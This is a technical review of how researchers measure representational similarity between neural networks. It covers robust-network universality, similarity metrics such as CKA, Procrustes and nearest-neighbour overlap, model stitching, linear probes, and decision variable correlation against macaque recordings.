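Umar and Laio emphasise that networks with the same error can have different degrees of alignment. When $n$ is greater than $d$, raising the signal-to-noise ratio made the representations more aligned but did not change the error on new inputs. This seems to depend on how they measured error. They apparently raised the ratio by making the rule stronger while keeping the noise fixed, which makes the targets larger. The same absolute error is then a smaller fraction of the targets, so the better-aligned networks were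 also more accurate in relative terms.

The linear networks also don't have the same outputs. Each network in Umar and Laio's model has a single output, and its hidden representation is that output multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, so the correlation $\rho$ between two networks' representations is also the correlation between their outputs. Two such networks can have equal errors and poorly aligned representations, but only because their outputs differ. Braun and colleagues' networks, by contrast, keep the same outputs while their representations change.

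Umar and Laio also trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Replacing some of the training labels with random ones made the networks' last hidden layers less similar, and the similarity was again lowest near the interpolation threshold. Somepalli and colleagues found that the decision regions of networks trained from different seeds also agreed least near that threshold. Representations and decision regions therefore both seem to become less reproducible, at least near this threshold.

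## Networks with similar representations and different predictions

Braun and colleagues greatly changed a network's hidden layer while keeping its outputs fixed. Conversely, networks A and B share a hidden layer but disagree on half the square because their readouts differ. Some of the best evidence that trained networks can also have similar representations but make different predictions comes from a dispute over whether networks that are hard to fool all become similar.

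### The claim that robust networks converge

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, claimed that adversarially trained networks converge on similar representations, whatever their architecture. For each image $x$ with label $y$, adversarial training looks for the change $\delta$ that most increases the network's error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y).$$

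The network then learns to give $x+\delta^*$ the label $y$. The change $\delta^*$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. Training with a larger $\varepsilon$ makes a network more robust, meaning harder to fool, but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

Robust networks might converge because they can't rely on any feature that a tiny change to the pixels would erase. If this rules out most of the features they could otherwise use, networks with different architectures have fewer ways to differ.

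Jones and colleagues also argued that ordinary comparisons make networks look more alike than they are. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary networks, one with a neuron that detects cat ears and the other with a neuron that detects cat tails. The features are different, but they usually appear in the same photographs. Suppose that half the images show cats, and that ears and tails are each visible, independently, in 95% of those. The correlation between the two neurons is then 0.90, so their CKA score is about 0.82.

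To separate such features, Jones and colleagues used inverted images. They start with a seed image, such as a toucan, and a target image from a different category, such as a cat. Gradient descent then changes the seed's pixels until the network's representation of it is close to its representation of the target. If $h(x)$ is the final hidden representation of an image $x$, the search minimises

$$\frac{\lVert h(s) - h(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert h(x)\rVert_2},$$

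where $x$ is the target and $s$ starts out as the seed. A network that uses only tails turns the toucan into a toucan with a cat's tail. Adding ears would not bring the representation any closer to the target's, so the search has no reason to add them. When the other network receives this image, its ear neuron stays off, which exposes the difference.

Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA score between pairs was 0.67 on ordinary images but much lower on inverted ones. Similarity between architectures increased as the networks became more robust. The universality hypothesis is that networks learn the same features regardless of their architecture or initial weights. Jones's modified universality hypothesis limits this claim to networks under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness. If the modified version is true, a researcher could learn something about many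 networks by studying one robust network closely.

### Three more measures of representational similarity

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) retested the claim in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They point out that earlier work mainly compared representations rather than predictions, relied heavily on linear CKA, and used only ImageNet. Their study adds output agreement, two more datasets and three more measures of representational similarity.

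Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains:

$$d(R, R') = \min_Q \lVert RQ - R'\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert R\rVert_F^2 + \lVert R'\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert R^{\top}R'\rVert_*}.$$

$R$ and $R'$ are the centred tables of activations, with one row per input, and $Q$ is the rotation or reflection. The last term, $\lVert R^{\top}R'\rVert_*$, is the sum of the singular values of $R^{\top}R'$, which measure how strongly the two representations vary together along matched pairs of directions. The numerator of linear CKA sums the squares of these singular values, so it gives the strongest directions much more weight.

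Suppose two networks' representations each have one direction with a variance of 100 and a hundred others with a variance of 1 each. The representations match perfectly in the first direction and are unrelated in the rest, so they share half their total variance, but their CKA score is 0.99. Klabunde and colleagues scale both tables to a norm of 1 and report Procrustes similarity as $(2-d)/2$, which is 0.5 here. After the scaling, $d$ can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so the lowest possible similarity is 0.29, although they describe the scale as running from 0 to 1. A Procrustes similarity of 0.3 therefore indicates almost no linear relationship.

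Nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity ignores the overall arrangement and looks only at which inputs are close together. For each input $i$, it finds the set $\mathcal{N}_i$ of the ten inputs with the most similar representations in each network, and computes

$$\text{Jaccard}(R, R') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_i(R) \cap \mathcal{N}_i(R')|}{|\mathcal{N}_i(R) \cup \mathcal{N}_i(R')|}.$$

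If the two networks share eight of the ten neighbours, the lists contain twelve different inputs between them, and the score for that input is 8/12, or 0.67. This measure can reveal differences within a category that barely affect CKA. Two networks might both place all photographs of lorries in one tight cluster and all photographs of frogs in another, far away. CKA would be close to 1 even if the networks arranged the lorries within their cluster in unrelated ways, but few of the lorries' nearest neighbours would match.

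Representation topology divergence compares the shapes that the inputs form in two networks' representations. It links every pair of inputs whose representations are closer than some threshold, then gradually raises the threshold. As it rises, separate clusters join up, and loops form and fill in. The measure adds up the strengths of the differences between these features in the two networks. It could detect, for example, that one network arranges pictures of a rotating object in a closed ring while the other leaves a gap in the ring, even though most neighbours and distances are the same. It has no fixed scale, so it is useful for following trends but is little help in judging whether two networks are similar in absolute terms. Klabunde and colleagues negate it so that higher values mean greater similarity.

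All four measures are unaffected by rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling. Two representations that differ only in these ways are therefore equivalent under all four, but the measures can vary in how heavily they penalize any other difference.

### Similarity and agreement as robustness rises

On ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories, Klabunde and colleagues compared seven convolutional networks: four ResNets of different depths and widths, a ResNeXt, a DenseNet and a VGG. They used values of $\varepsilon$ from 0, which is ordinary training, to 3. They used the same range for four networks on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 categories, but stopped at 1 on CIFAR-10, where the images are smaller. They compared pairs of networks trained on the same data with the same $\varepsilon$, both at the penultimate layer, whose activations feed the readout, and at the output.

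Training with even a small $\varepsilon$ makes a network much more robust. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet-1k images correctly, but only 26.0% under attacks of length 0.25. The version trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 classified 74.1% of ordinary images and 67.4% of attacked ones correctly.

Representations on ImageNet-1k became more similar by all four measures as robustness increased, which supports Jones and colleagues. But average output agreement on ordinary images fell. The team also compared the networks' full probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each network's probabilities are from the average of the two. Those scores didn't converge either, and they varied more between pairs of highly robust networks.

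The rise in similarity did not appear consistently in the other datasets. On ordinary images from ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity had a statistically significant rank correlation with robustness. Similarity was high in absolute terms on ImageNet-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

These failures to replicate are weaker evidence than they look. Four networks make only six pairs at each value of $\varepsilon$, so a moderate trend on ImageNet-100 could easily fail to reach statistical significance. On CIFAR-10, several networks seem to have trained poorly, which may partly explain the low similarity between them. Even without adversarial training, the ResNeXt classified only 81.5% of test images correctly, compared with 94.2% for the DenseNet.

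On inverted images, by contrast, output agreement rose with robustness on ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10. Representational similarity also rose with robustness on these images, on all three datasets. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), which independently proposed much the same test, also found high similarity between different architectures after adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

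The pictures help explain this. Inverting an image with an ordinary network produces a picture that looks almost exactly like the seed, so another network may well give it the seed's label. Inversion with a robust network adds visible parts of the target. For a photograph of a fish, it added fins and skin texture but not the dark background. Another robust network can recognise a fish from those parts, even if the two networks sometimes label real photographs differently.

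However, inversion matches the whole penultimate layer, including activations that the readout doesn't use. For networks A and B, it would copy both coordinates of the target, so the networks would agree on every inverted point, just as they do on the data. Higher agreement on inverted images therefore suggests that robust networks extract similar features, but it doesn't show that their readouts use those features in the same way.

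The number of search steps may also matter. Klabunde and colleagues report changing each seed in three steps, whereas Jones's published code uses 2,000 by default. With only three steps, some images may stop well short of the target's representation and keep features of the seed that the network uses. That would make the test less reliable, but it wouldn't by itself explain why agreement rises with robustness.

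### Whether lower accuracy explains the disagreement

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1k from 69.8% to 53.1% for ResNet-18 and from 77.9% to 69.7% for the widest ResNet. Less accurate networks can disagree on more images, so falling agreement does not necessarily mean that their decision rules are diverging.

Klabunde and colleagues reply that accuracy does not force agreement to be as low as it is. Observed agreement was well below the ceiling set by the differences in accuracy. Averaging over all 21 pairs of the seven networks, using the published accuracies, gives these limits:

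| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, $\varepsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Highest possible agreement | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| Both networks right, if errors are independent | 57% | 40% |
| Lowest possible agreement | 51.1% | 26.1% |

The ceiling falls by less than four points, so agreement could have been much higher. But the ceiling is only the highest agreement that the networks' accuracies allow, and it doesn't indicate how much agreement is likely. The floor falls by 25 points, and the share of images that both networks would get right by chance falls by 17 points.

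Error consistency measures how much two networks' mistakes overlap, after correction for the overlap expected by chance given their accuracies. It can stay the same while their agreement falls. Suppose that two networks have the average accuracy at each stage, before and after adversarial training, and an error consistency of 0.6 at both. If they give the same wrong label half the time when both are wrong, their agreement would fall from about 77% to 68%.

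Klabunde and colleagues report that observed agreement increased relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values. They caution that the lowest value is unlikely, because the networks' correct answers would have to overlap as little as possible and the networks could never give the same wrong label. Still, the falling agreement is poor evidence that robust networks become less alike in how they classify images. It is much better evidence against the strict form of universality, which requires near-identical predictions and so should put agreement close to the highest possible value.

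A few irregular networks may also have affected the trend. Stronger adversarial training (a larger $\varepsilon$) normally lowers accuracy, but the DenseNet was less accurate at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 (60.1%) than at 3 (66.1%), and the ResNeXt was less accurate at 0.5 (59.7%) than at 3 (65.9%).

### Tracing the difference to the readout

Two networks' representations might be similar on average but differ on the images that cause their predictions to disagree. To check this, Klabunde and colleagues compared the representations of pairs of the most robust ImageNet-1k networks, separately for images on which a pair agreed and images on which it disagreed. The representations were more similar on the images with conflicting predictions according to linear CKA, Procrustes and topology divergence. They were slightly less similar on those images according to Jaccard similarity, but the medians differed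 by less than one neighbour out of ten.

Only the readout remained to be tested. The team removed the trained readouts from the networks with an $\varepsilon$ of 3 and froze everything else. They then trained a new linear layer on each representation, starting from random weights and making 30 passes through the ordinary ImageNet-1k training images. Such a layer is called a probe, because its accuracy shows what a simple classifier can read from the frozen representation.

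The probes were less accurate and somewhat less robust than the original readouts, but they agreed with each other more. They even agreed more than the original networks with ordinary training did. The exceptions were pairs that included the ResNet-18 probe, which performed poorly. Lower accuracy would normally reduce agreement, so it can't explain this increase. The similar representations evidently allow more similar predictions than the original readouts gave.

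Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original readouts didn't have enough time to converge. Earlier work found that layers near the input settle before later ones, so each readout may have spent much of training on representations that were still changing. By the time the representations had become similar, there might have been too little training left for the readouts to do the same.

This fits the result, but the experiment changed more than the timing. The original readouts were trained on attacked images, with the attacks tailored to each network, while the probes were all trained on the same unaltered photographs. The probes were also easier to train, because fitting a linear layer to fixed representations with the usual classification loss is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Any of these differences could have raised agreement.

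Training new readouts on attacked images would test whether the choice of images matters. Training probes on ordinary networks would show whether retraining raises agreement for any network or mainly for robust ones. If ordinary networks gained as much, the result would have little to do with robustness.

Whatever the explanation, an engineer who needs two robust networks to give more consistent labels may be able to achieve this by retraining only their last layers, with some loss of accuracy. The engineer could not have told from a high similarity score between the representations that the networks' original labels conflicted.

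### Weaknesses of CKA and conflicts between measures

A few data points can dominate a CKA score, as Nguyen and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose two networks with at least 100 neurons in the chosen layer have unrelated representations of 1,000 inputs, each a vector of length 1, but both represent one additional input with a vector of length 100. CKA compares the networks' tables of dot products, and each table then has one entry of about 10,000, while nearly all the others are tiny. The score is above 0.99, even though the networks' representations of the other 1,000 inputs are unrelated.

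Also in 2022, Cui and colleagues found that the choice of inputs can determine similarity scores in early layers. Photographs resemble one another to different degrees before they enter a network, and layers close to the input tend to preserve those resemblances. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, Davari and colleagues showed in 2023 that one can push CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

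CKA also tends to give wide layers high scores even when they are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive the effect for layers of $d$ neurons compared on $n$ inputs. If the neurons vary equally and independently, the score between two unrelated layers grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$. Including the second-order effect of width on the denominator, it comes to about

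$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 2,048 neurons, as in the penultimate layer of a standard ResNet-50, this is 0.23 for 7,000 inputs and 0.41 for 3,000. The effect is usually smaller in trained networks because their neurons are correlated. Chance overlap between lists of $k$ nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.1% for ten neighbours among 10,000 inputs, and doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

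This could help explain the puzzling result for images with conflicting predictions. If two networks disagreed on fewer images than they agreed on, the conflicting images would have the higher chance-level CKA score. Gröger and colleagues show that Procrustes has a similar bias. Topology divergence adds up differences between features, so a smaller group of inputs could also have a smaller total. Jaccard similarity, which has little of this bias, was the only measure that was lower for the conflicting images. Comparing groups of equal size would be a simple check.

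The rise in similarity on ImageNet-1k is harder to explain this way, because a given architecture has the same width at every $\varepsilon$. But adversarial training could change how many directions carry most of the variance, and therefore the score expected by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the rows of one table many times, so that the two tables' rows no longer correspond to the same inputs, and recomputing the score each time. They take a threshold from the shuffled scores, set any score at or below it to zero, and rescale higher scores so that a perfect score stays at 1. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, linear rescaling turns a raw score of 0.7 into 0.5.

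They applied this correction to a broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that representations grow more alike as networks get larger, even between image and text networks. After correction, the trend largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures but remained for nearest neighbours. As networks grew, their representations increasingly matched in which inputs were close together, but not in how far apart the inputs were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how to interpret strong agreement on neighbours when global similarity is weak.

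Different similarity measures sometimes give similar results. Khaous and Wisniewski compared pre-trained speech models with simple spectral features using RSA, CKA and Procrustes, and found an advantage for the pre-trained models of the same order of magnitude with all three. Earlier, in 2021, Ding and colleagues had changed representations in ways known to affect what a network computes, and found that only some measures detected the changes.

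Similarity measures can be compared by testing whether they recover a known difference. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 35 vision models, grouped into families by architecture and training method. The test measured how far the average similarity within families exceeded the average between families, in units of the typical spread of the scores. The gap was 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for linear CKA, while linear predictivity separated the families less well. So CKA can be very good at telling architectures apart, despite its weaknesses. But success at this task doesn't show that a measure can predict whether two networks will give the same labels. The robust ImageNet-1k networks had high CKA scores but disagreed on many labels.

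Klabunde and colleagues recommend using representational measures for exploration and checking any conclusion with further experiments. Their evidence for the claim that robust networks converge is strongest for nearest neighbours. Of the four measures, only Jaccard similarity, which compares nearest neighbours, correlated significantly with robustness on all three datasets, and it is also the least affected by layer width.

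## Testing whether one network can use another's representation

Fitting new readouts to robust networks made the networks' labels agree more, which suggests that their representations can support similar decisions. Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's representation by connecting the early layers of one to the late layers of the other.

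### How stitching works

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the late layers is the receiver. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer in each network and freeze all the weights of both.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Put a small trainable layer, the stitch, between them. In convolutional networks this is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image.
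4. Train only the stitch, usually on labelled data for the task.
5. Compare the combined network's test accuracy with the receiver's own.

If the combination is about as accurate as the receiver, the sender's representation contains the information that the receiver's late layers use, in a form that the stitch can convert. The test requires a simple stitch, because one as powerful as a whole network could classify the images itself and pass the receiver a code for the answer.

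Networks A and C pass this test. The stitch from C to A copies $x_1$ to A's first neuron, and the stitch from A to C drops A's second neuron. Both stitched networks give every input the same label as the original receiver, although the CKA score between A and C was only 0.01 across the square.

### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega explain stitching through usable information, which is the information that a given set of predictors can extract from a representation. Call the set $\mathcal{V}$. It might contain all linear classifiers, for example. Let $\ell_Z$ be the lowest average loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it predicts the label $Y$ from the representation $Z$, and let $\ell_0$ be the lowest loss without any input. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual one for classifiers. The usable information is the difference:

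$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = \ell_0 - \ell_Z.$$

Suppose $Z$ consists of two random bits, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two bits determine the label, so in the ordinary sense $Z$ contains all the information about it. But no straight line separates the two classes. A linear classifier reaches its lowest loss by always giving each label a probability of 50%, so the usable information for linear classifiers is zero.

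Stitching concerns a conditional version of this quantity, namely how much the receiver's representation $Z_2$ adds for someone who already has the sender's representation $Z_1$. Let $h_2$ be the receiver's late layers, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed stitches and $L$ the average loss. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains $h_2$ and every combination of $h_2$ with an allowed stitch, then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\ \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(h_2(s(Z_1))\big) - L\big(h_2(Z_2)\big)\Big).$$

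If the receiver has a loss of 0.20 and the best stitched network has a loss of 0.35, the receiver's representation has 0.15 units of usable information that the sender's lacks. If the stitched network has a lower loss than the receiver, this information gap is zero. Training a stitch to lower its loss therefore estimates the gap.

### Why one direction is not enough

A stitch between two representations can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. For example, a stitch from a layer's input to its output works trivially if it can be as complex as the layer. A stitch from the output back to the input fails if the layer discarded something that the task needs.

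Almudévar and Ortega therefore train a stitch in each direction, divide each stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's own accuracy, and use the lower ratio as the score. For example, if both receiving networks reach 80% alone and the stitched networks reach 72% and 40%, the ratios are 0.9 and 0.5, so the score is 0.5.

They also claim that, with perfect readouts and unlimited stitches, stitching succeeds in both directions if and only if the two representations contain the same information about the label. Representations with the same information can always be stitched both ways, but success in both directions does not imply that they contain the same information.

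One step of the proof is invalid, because equal losses don't imply that neither representation adds anything to the other. Suppose half of a group of patients are ill, and two tests are each right for 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, with independent errors. One network's representation is the first test's result, and the other's is the second's. The best possible readout gives the test result a probability of 90%. A stitch that passes the result along unchanged then works perfectly in both directions, because the two losses are equal. But the tests disagree for 18% of patients, and a doctor with both results knows more than a doctor with one.

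Two-way stitching therefore shows that two representations are about equally useful for a task. They can still be useful on different inputs.

### The power of the stitch

Almudévar and Ortega use the same framework for representational similarity by replacing the label with the other network's representation. Their score is the share of its variance that the best allowed map can reproduce, again taking the lower of the two directions:

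$$S(Z_1 \to Z_2) = 1 - \frac{\min_{\psi \in \mathcal{V}} \text{MSE}(Z_2, \psi(Z_1))}{\text{Var}(Z_2)}.$$

Here $\psi$ is a map from one representation to the other and MSE is the mean squared error. Enlarging the set of allowed maps can never lower the score, because the original maps are still available.

The score can depend heavily on which maps are allowed. The two linear networks that copied their input computed the same function, but one had the representation $(x_1, x_2)$ and the other $(x_1 + 10x_2,\ x_2)$. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the score is 1 with any linear map and 0.51 with a rotation and uniform scaling. With only a rotation, it is about −41 because a rotation can't shrink the second representation to the size of the first, so the score can fall outside the intended range of 0 to 1.

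The experiments covered 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image networks, with 14 architectures and six datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. More powerful maps raised the similarity score for every pair. Stitching was often asymmetric, and although the difference between the two directions was most often near zero, it could be large.

Almudévar and Ortega then compared standard measures with the score for rotation and scaling, but only in fully connected networks. The score explained 93.7% of the variance in CKA and 91.2% in RSA, but 65.0% in SVCCA, a variant of canonical correlation analysis that keeps only the strongest directions. CKA is therefore a good stand-in for how well a rotation and rescaling can turn one layer into another, at least in these networks. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the kind of similarity that CKA measures,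 to derive a bound on the error after stitching.

As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that the stitched network's accuracy was at least 95% of the receiver's also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also reached that level, because a stitch only has to preserve the information required for the task. Almudévar and Ortega tested only supervised image classifiers, none of them transformers, and did not compare convolutional networks with fully connected ones.

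### From fine tasks to coarse ones

Two representations can be equivalent for one task and different for another. Almudévar and Ortega prove that equivalence on a detailed task implies equivalence on any coarser version of it. If two representations contain the same information about whether something is an oak, a maple or not a tree, they also contain the same information about whether it is a tree. The reverse doesn't hold, because a network can discard the species and still keep the information about whether something is a tree.

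They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 labels fall into 20 broader groups. The networks had learned the 100 labels, and only their readouts were replaced for the 20 groups. Similarity was almost always at least as high on the 20 groups as on the 100 labels. The theorem covers only perfect equivalence, so this result is useful evidence that the ordering also holds for imperfect matches.

Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task. Two representations that are equivalent for that task contain the same information about the input, which is how Almudévar and Ortega define representational similarity in the strict sense. Representations that are similar in this sense are also functionally similar for every task whose labels the input determines.

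This is compatible with the results for the robust ImageNet networks, which had similar representations but often gave different labels. Functional similarity in Almudévar and Ortega's sense means that two perfect readouts, each extracting everything its representation contains about the label, would make the same predictions. Existing readouts can still disagree, and the ImageNet readouts were far from perfect. The theorem also requires more than a high CKA score, because neither representation may contain anything about the input that the other lacks.

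The disagreement between A and B needs a different explanation, because their hidden layers are identical and their readouts are perfect on the two-cluster data. They agree on those data, as the theorem requires, and disagree only in the empty quarters of the square, where there are no correct labels to judge a readout against.

A successful stitch can even mask this disagreement. If the stitch copies $x_1$, suitably scaled, into the position where B's readout normally receives $x_2$, then A's hidden layer joined to B's readout gives A's labels everywhere.

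### Stitching networks that use different cues

Researchers have often taken a successful stitch as a sign that two networks capture similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with ResNet-18s and handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The receiver had learned to classify digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to use shape. One sender had learned to classify the background colour of randomly chosen digits. The researchers trained the stitch on images in which a given digit always had the same background colour. At all five layers they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

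B and C behave the same way. C's hidden layer contains only $x_1$ and B's readout uses only $x_2$, but a stitch that multiplies $x_1$ by 10 and sends it to B's second neuron classifies both clusters perfectly.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on greyscale digits. The stitch learned to map each colour to a digit's label. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on its own digits, and the combined network was 100% accurate on the patches at every layer. They then drew one random vector for each class and used 6,000 noisy copies of each vector in place of the sender's representations. These also stitched successfully.

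They repeated the idea with larger networks. The "stylised" network in the table had learned from images with misleading textures, which forced it to rely on shape. The stitch was just before the readout:

| Sender | Receiver | Stitched accuracy | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | Stylised network | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised network | ImageNet network | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network, 10 classes | Birdsong network | 88.4% | 78.0% |
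| Clustered noise | ImageNet network | 100% | 76.1% |

Earlier layers were harder, and the clustered noise reached only 4% to 5% when the stitch came before either of the first two blocks of the ImageNet network.

In perhaps the clearest test, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch to shift every label by one, so that an image of a 7 came out as an 8. This worked too, especially in later layers. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart, but the stitch moved the cluster of 7s to where the network represents 8s.

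Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeds largely because the sender's representations are well clustered. Adding more noise to the artificial clusters lowered the stitched accuracy, which supports this explanation. Simple geometry also supports it. A linear map can send ten linearly independent points to any ten targets, and the centres of ten clusters in a layer with 512 neurons are very likely to be linearly independent. If the clusters are tight, the stitch can therefore match them to the receiver's classes in any order.

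*Model Stitching* (2022) had already raised doubts. It extended the method to layers of different shapes and, according to Smith and colleagues, reached high accuracy even when connecting a sender's late layers to a receiver's much earlier ones.

Some attempts failed, as with the stylised sender, but a failure is hard to interpret because it could mean either that no suitable linear map exists or that training didn't find one. Smith and colleagues also found that stitching a network to itself could raise its accuracy, so the stitch does some processing of its own.

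The colour result is correct by Almudévar and Ortega's definition, though, because the two representations contain the same information about the label when colour and digit always occur together. It doesn't follow that they contain the same information about the image. Data in which the cues vary separately would reveal the difference. If points filled all four corners of the square equally and $x_2$ determined the label, no stitch from C to B could do better than chance. But researchers often don't know which cues a network has learned, so they don't know which ones to separate.

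### Making the stitch sensitive to what the sender ignores

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a fix that doesn't require knowing the cues. They argue that ordinary stitching tests only whether the receiver can use the sender's representation, not whether it also ignores what the sender ignores.

For each training image, they follow Jones and colleagues in making an inverted image that the sender represents in almost the same way as the original, but they start from random noise. They then train the stitch on the inverted images, with the receiver's own response to each one as the target, and test the combined network on ordinary images.

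For C and B, an inverted point has the original's $x_1$ and an arbitrary $x_2$. C represents it the same way as the original, but B's label for it is effectively random. The stitch has to predict that label from $x_1$, which is impossible, so the combined network does no better than chance on the original data, compared with 100% accuracy under ordinary stitching.

The stitch's training target has to come from the receiver. If the stitch is trained on the correct labels of the original images instead, using inverted images makes almost no difference, because the sender represents them in nearly the same way as the originals and the labels haven't changed. Athanasiadis and colleagues ran this version as a check, and the stitched networks again worked well, which suggests that poorly made images do not explain the other results.

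In the main experiment, the receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and there were four senders:

- the same network;
- a network trained from another seed;
- a network whose early layers had learned without labels;
- a network trained on images with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class.

Athanasiadis and colleagues measured how likely the combined network and the receiver were to give the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities. All four senders scored highly in the deep layers with ordinary stitching. With inverted images, similarity fell more sharply from one sender to the next in the order listed, and it soon dropped to chance for the network that relied on the pixel.

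A second experiment added such pixels to the data after both networks had been trained without them. Ordinary stitches learned to exploit the pixels. Training on inverted images greatly reduced this and often almost eliminated it.

Earlier stitching work had found robust and ordinary networks to be similar. The new test, which uses inverted images, showed differences between them, and pairs of robust networks were the most similar of all. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' claim that robust networks converge. The pattern also held for other architectures and for ImageNet-100.

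But the test may be too strict for ordinary networks. The inversion starts from noise, and with an ordinary network the resulting image often still looks like noise. Two good classifiers can respond differently to noise while agreeing on nearly every photograph. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no "oracle" definition of functional similarity exists, so they judge the method by whether its results match intuition. That intuition is convincing for the added pixel, but much less so for two training runs that differ only in their seed.

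### Comparing the decision regions of probes

Another way to connect representations to decisions is to fit a new readout to each layer and compare the labels the readouts predict. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, used this method to follow a layer through training. They trained ResNet-18s and vision transformers for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), continuing long after the networks had fitted all their training images.

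At many points during training, they froze the network and trained a linear probe on the chosen layer, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then took probes for the same layer from two different epochs and used Somepalli and colleagues' plane method, with the same numbers of planes and points, to compare the labels the probes assigned. They call the resulting score decision region similarity.

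In the first layer of a ResNet-18 trained with Adam, CKA scores stayed high throughout training, which suggests that the layer hardly changed. But the similarity of the probes' decision regions varied much more, so even small changes in the activations affected what a linear classifier could do with them.

Late in training, the layer also became more similar, by CKA, to its random starting state than to its state when test error was low. The probes confirmed this return but suggested that it was temporary and that the layer could move away again by the end. The individual planes that Sharon and Dar drew are less clear on this point, because their regions late in training still looked roughly as they had at the start.

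Probes also show the shape of the decision regions, which a single CKA score can't. In vision transformers, the regions of probes on the deeper layers split into more pieces while the network was memorising unusual training images. The number of pieces then levelled off, after a slight fall in one case. In a ResNet-18, the number changed little on CIFAR-10 but rose similarly on photographs of house numbers.

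Part of any difference between two probes could come from the probes themselves. Training two probes on the same frozen layer from different seeds would measure that part and give a baseline for interpreting the scores between epochs.

The score also depends on the scale of individual neurons, as CKA does. Suppose one layer contains $x_1$ and $10x_2$, and another contains $10x_1$ and $x_2$, so both hold the same information. A probe trained by gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. For the two-cluster data, that boundary is almost horizontal for the first layer and almost vertical for the second, so the two probes would agree on only about 50% of the square.

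### Decision variable correlation

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare networks and brains by how strongly each one's activity favours one category over another for every image. For two categories, such as cars and boats, the method has three steps:

1. In each representation, find the direction that best separates the two categories, after reducing the representation to its 25 strongest dimensions.
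2. Record each image's position along that direction. This is its decision variable, and images near the middle are hard to classify.
3. Within each category, correlate the two systems' decision variables across images, then average the correlations over all pairs of categories.

Correlating within a category is important because any two accurate systems would correlate strongly across both categories just by separating cars from boats. Within the cars, they correlate only if both treat the same cars as more boat-like.

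Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each system's neurons into two halves and compute

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}},$$

where $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the typical correlation between halves of different systems and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the typical correlation between halves of the same system. If these are 0.4 and 0.8, the corrected value is 0.5.

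Without noise, A and B have a decision variable correlation of 1, because their hidden layers are identical. For A and C it is 0.71. The best direction in A's layer on the two-cluster data weighs both coordinates equally, which gives $x_1 + x_2$, while C's layer has only $x_1$. Like a probe, the method replaces the network's own readout with a new one, so A and C can get a lower score than A and B even though A and C give identical labels everywhere.

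The main data came from two macaque monkeys that viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey in V4 and IT, two areas of the brain that process visual objects. The networks' representations came from their penultimate layers:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
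| Robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

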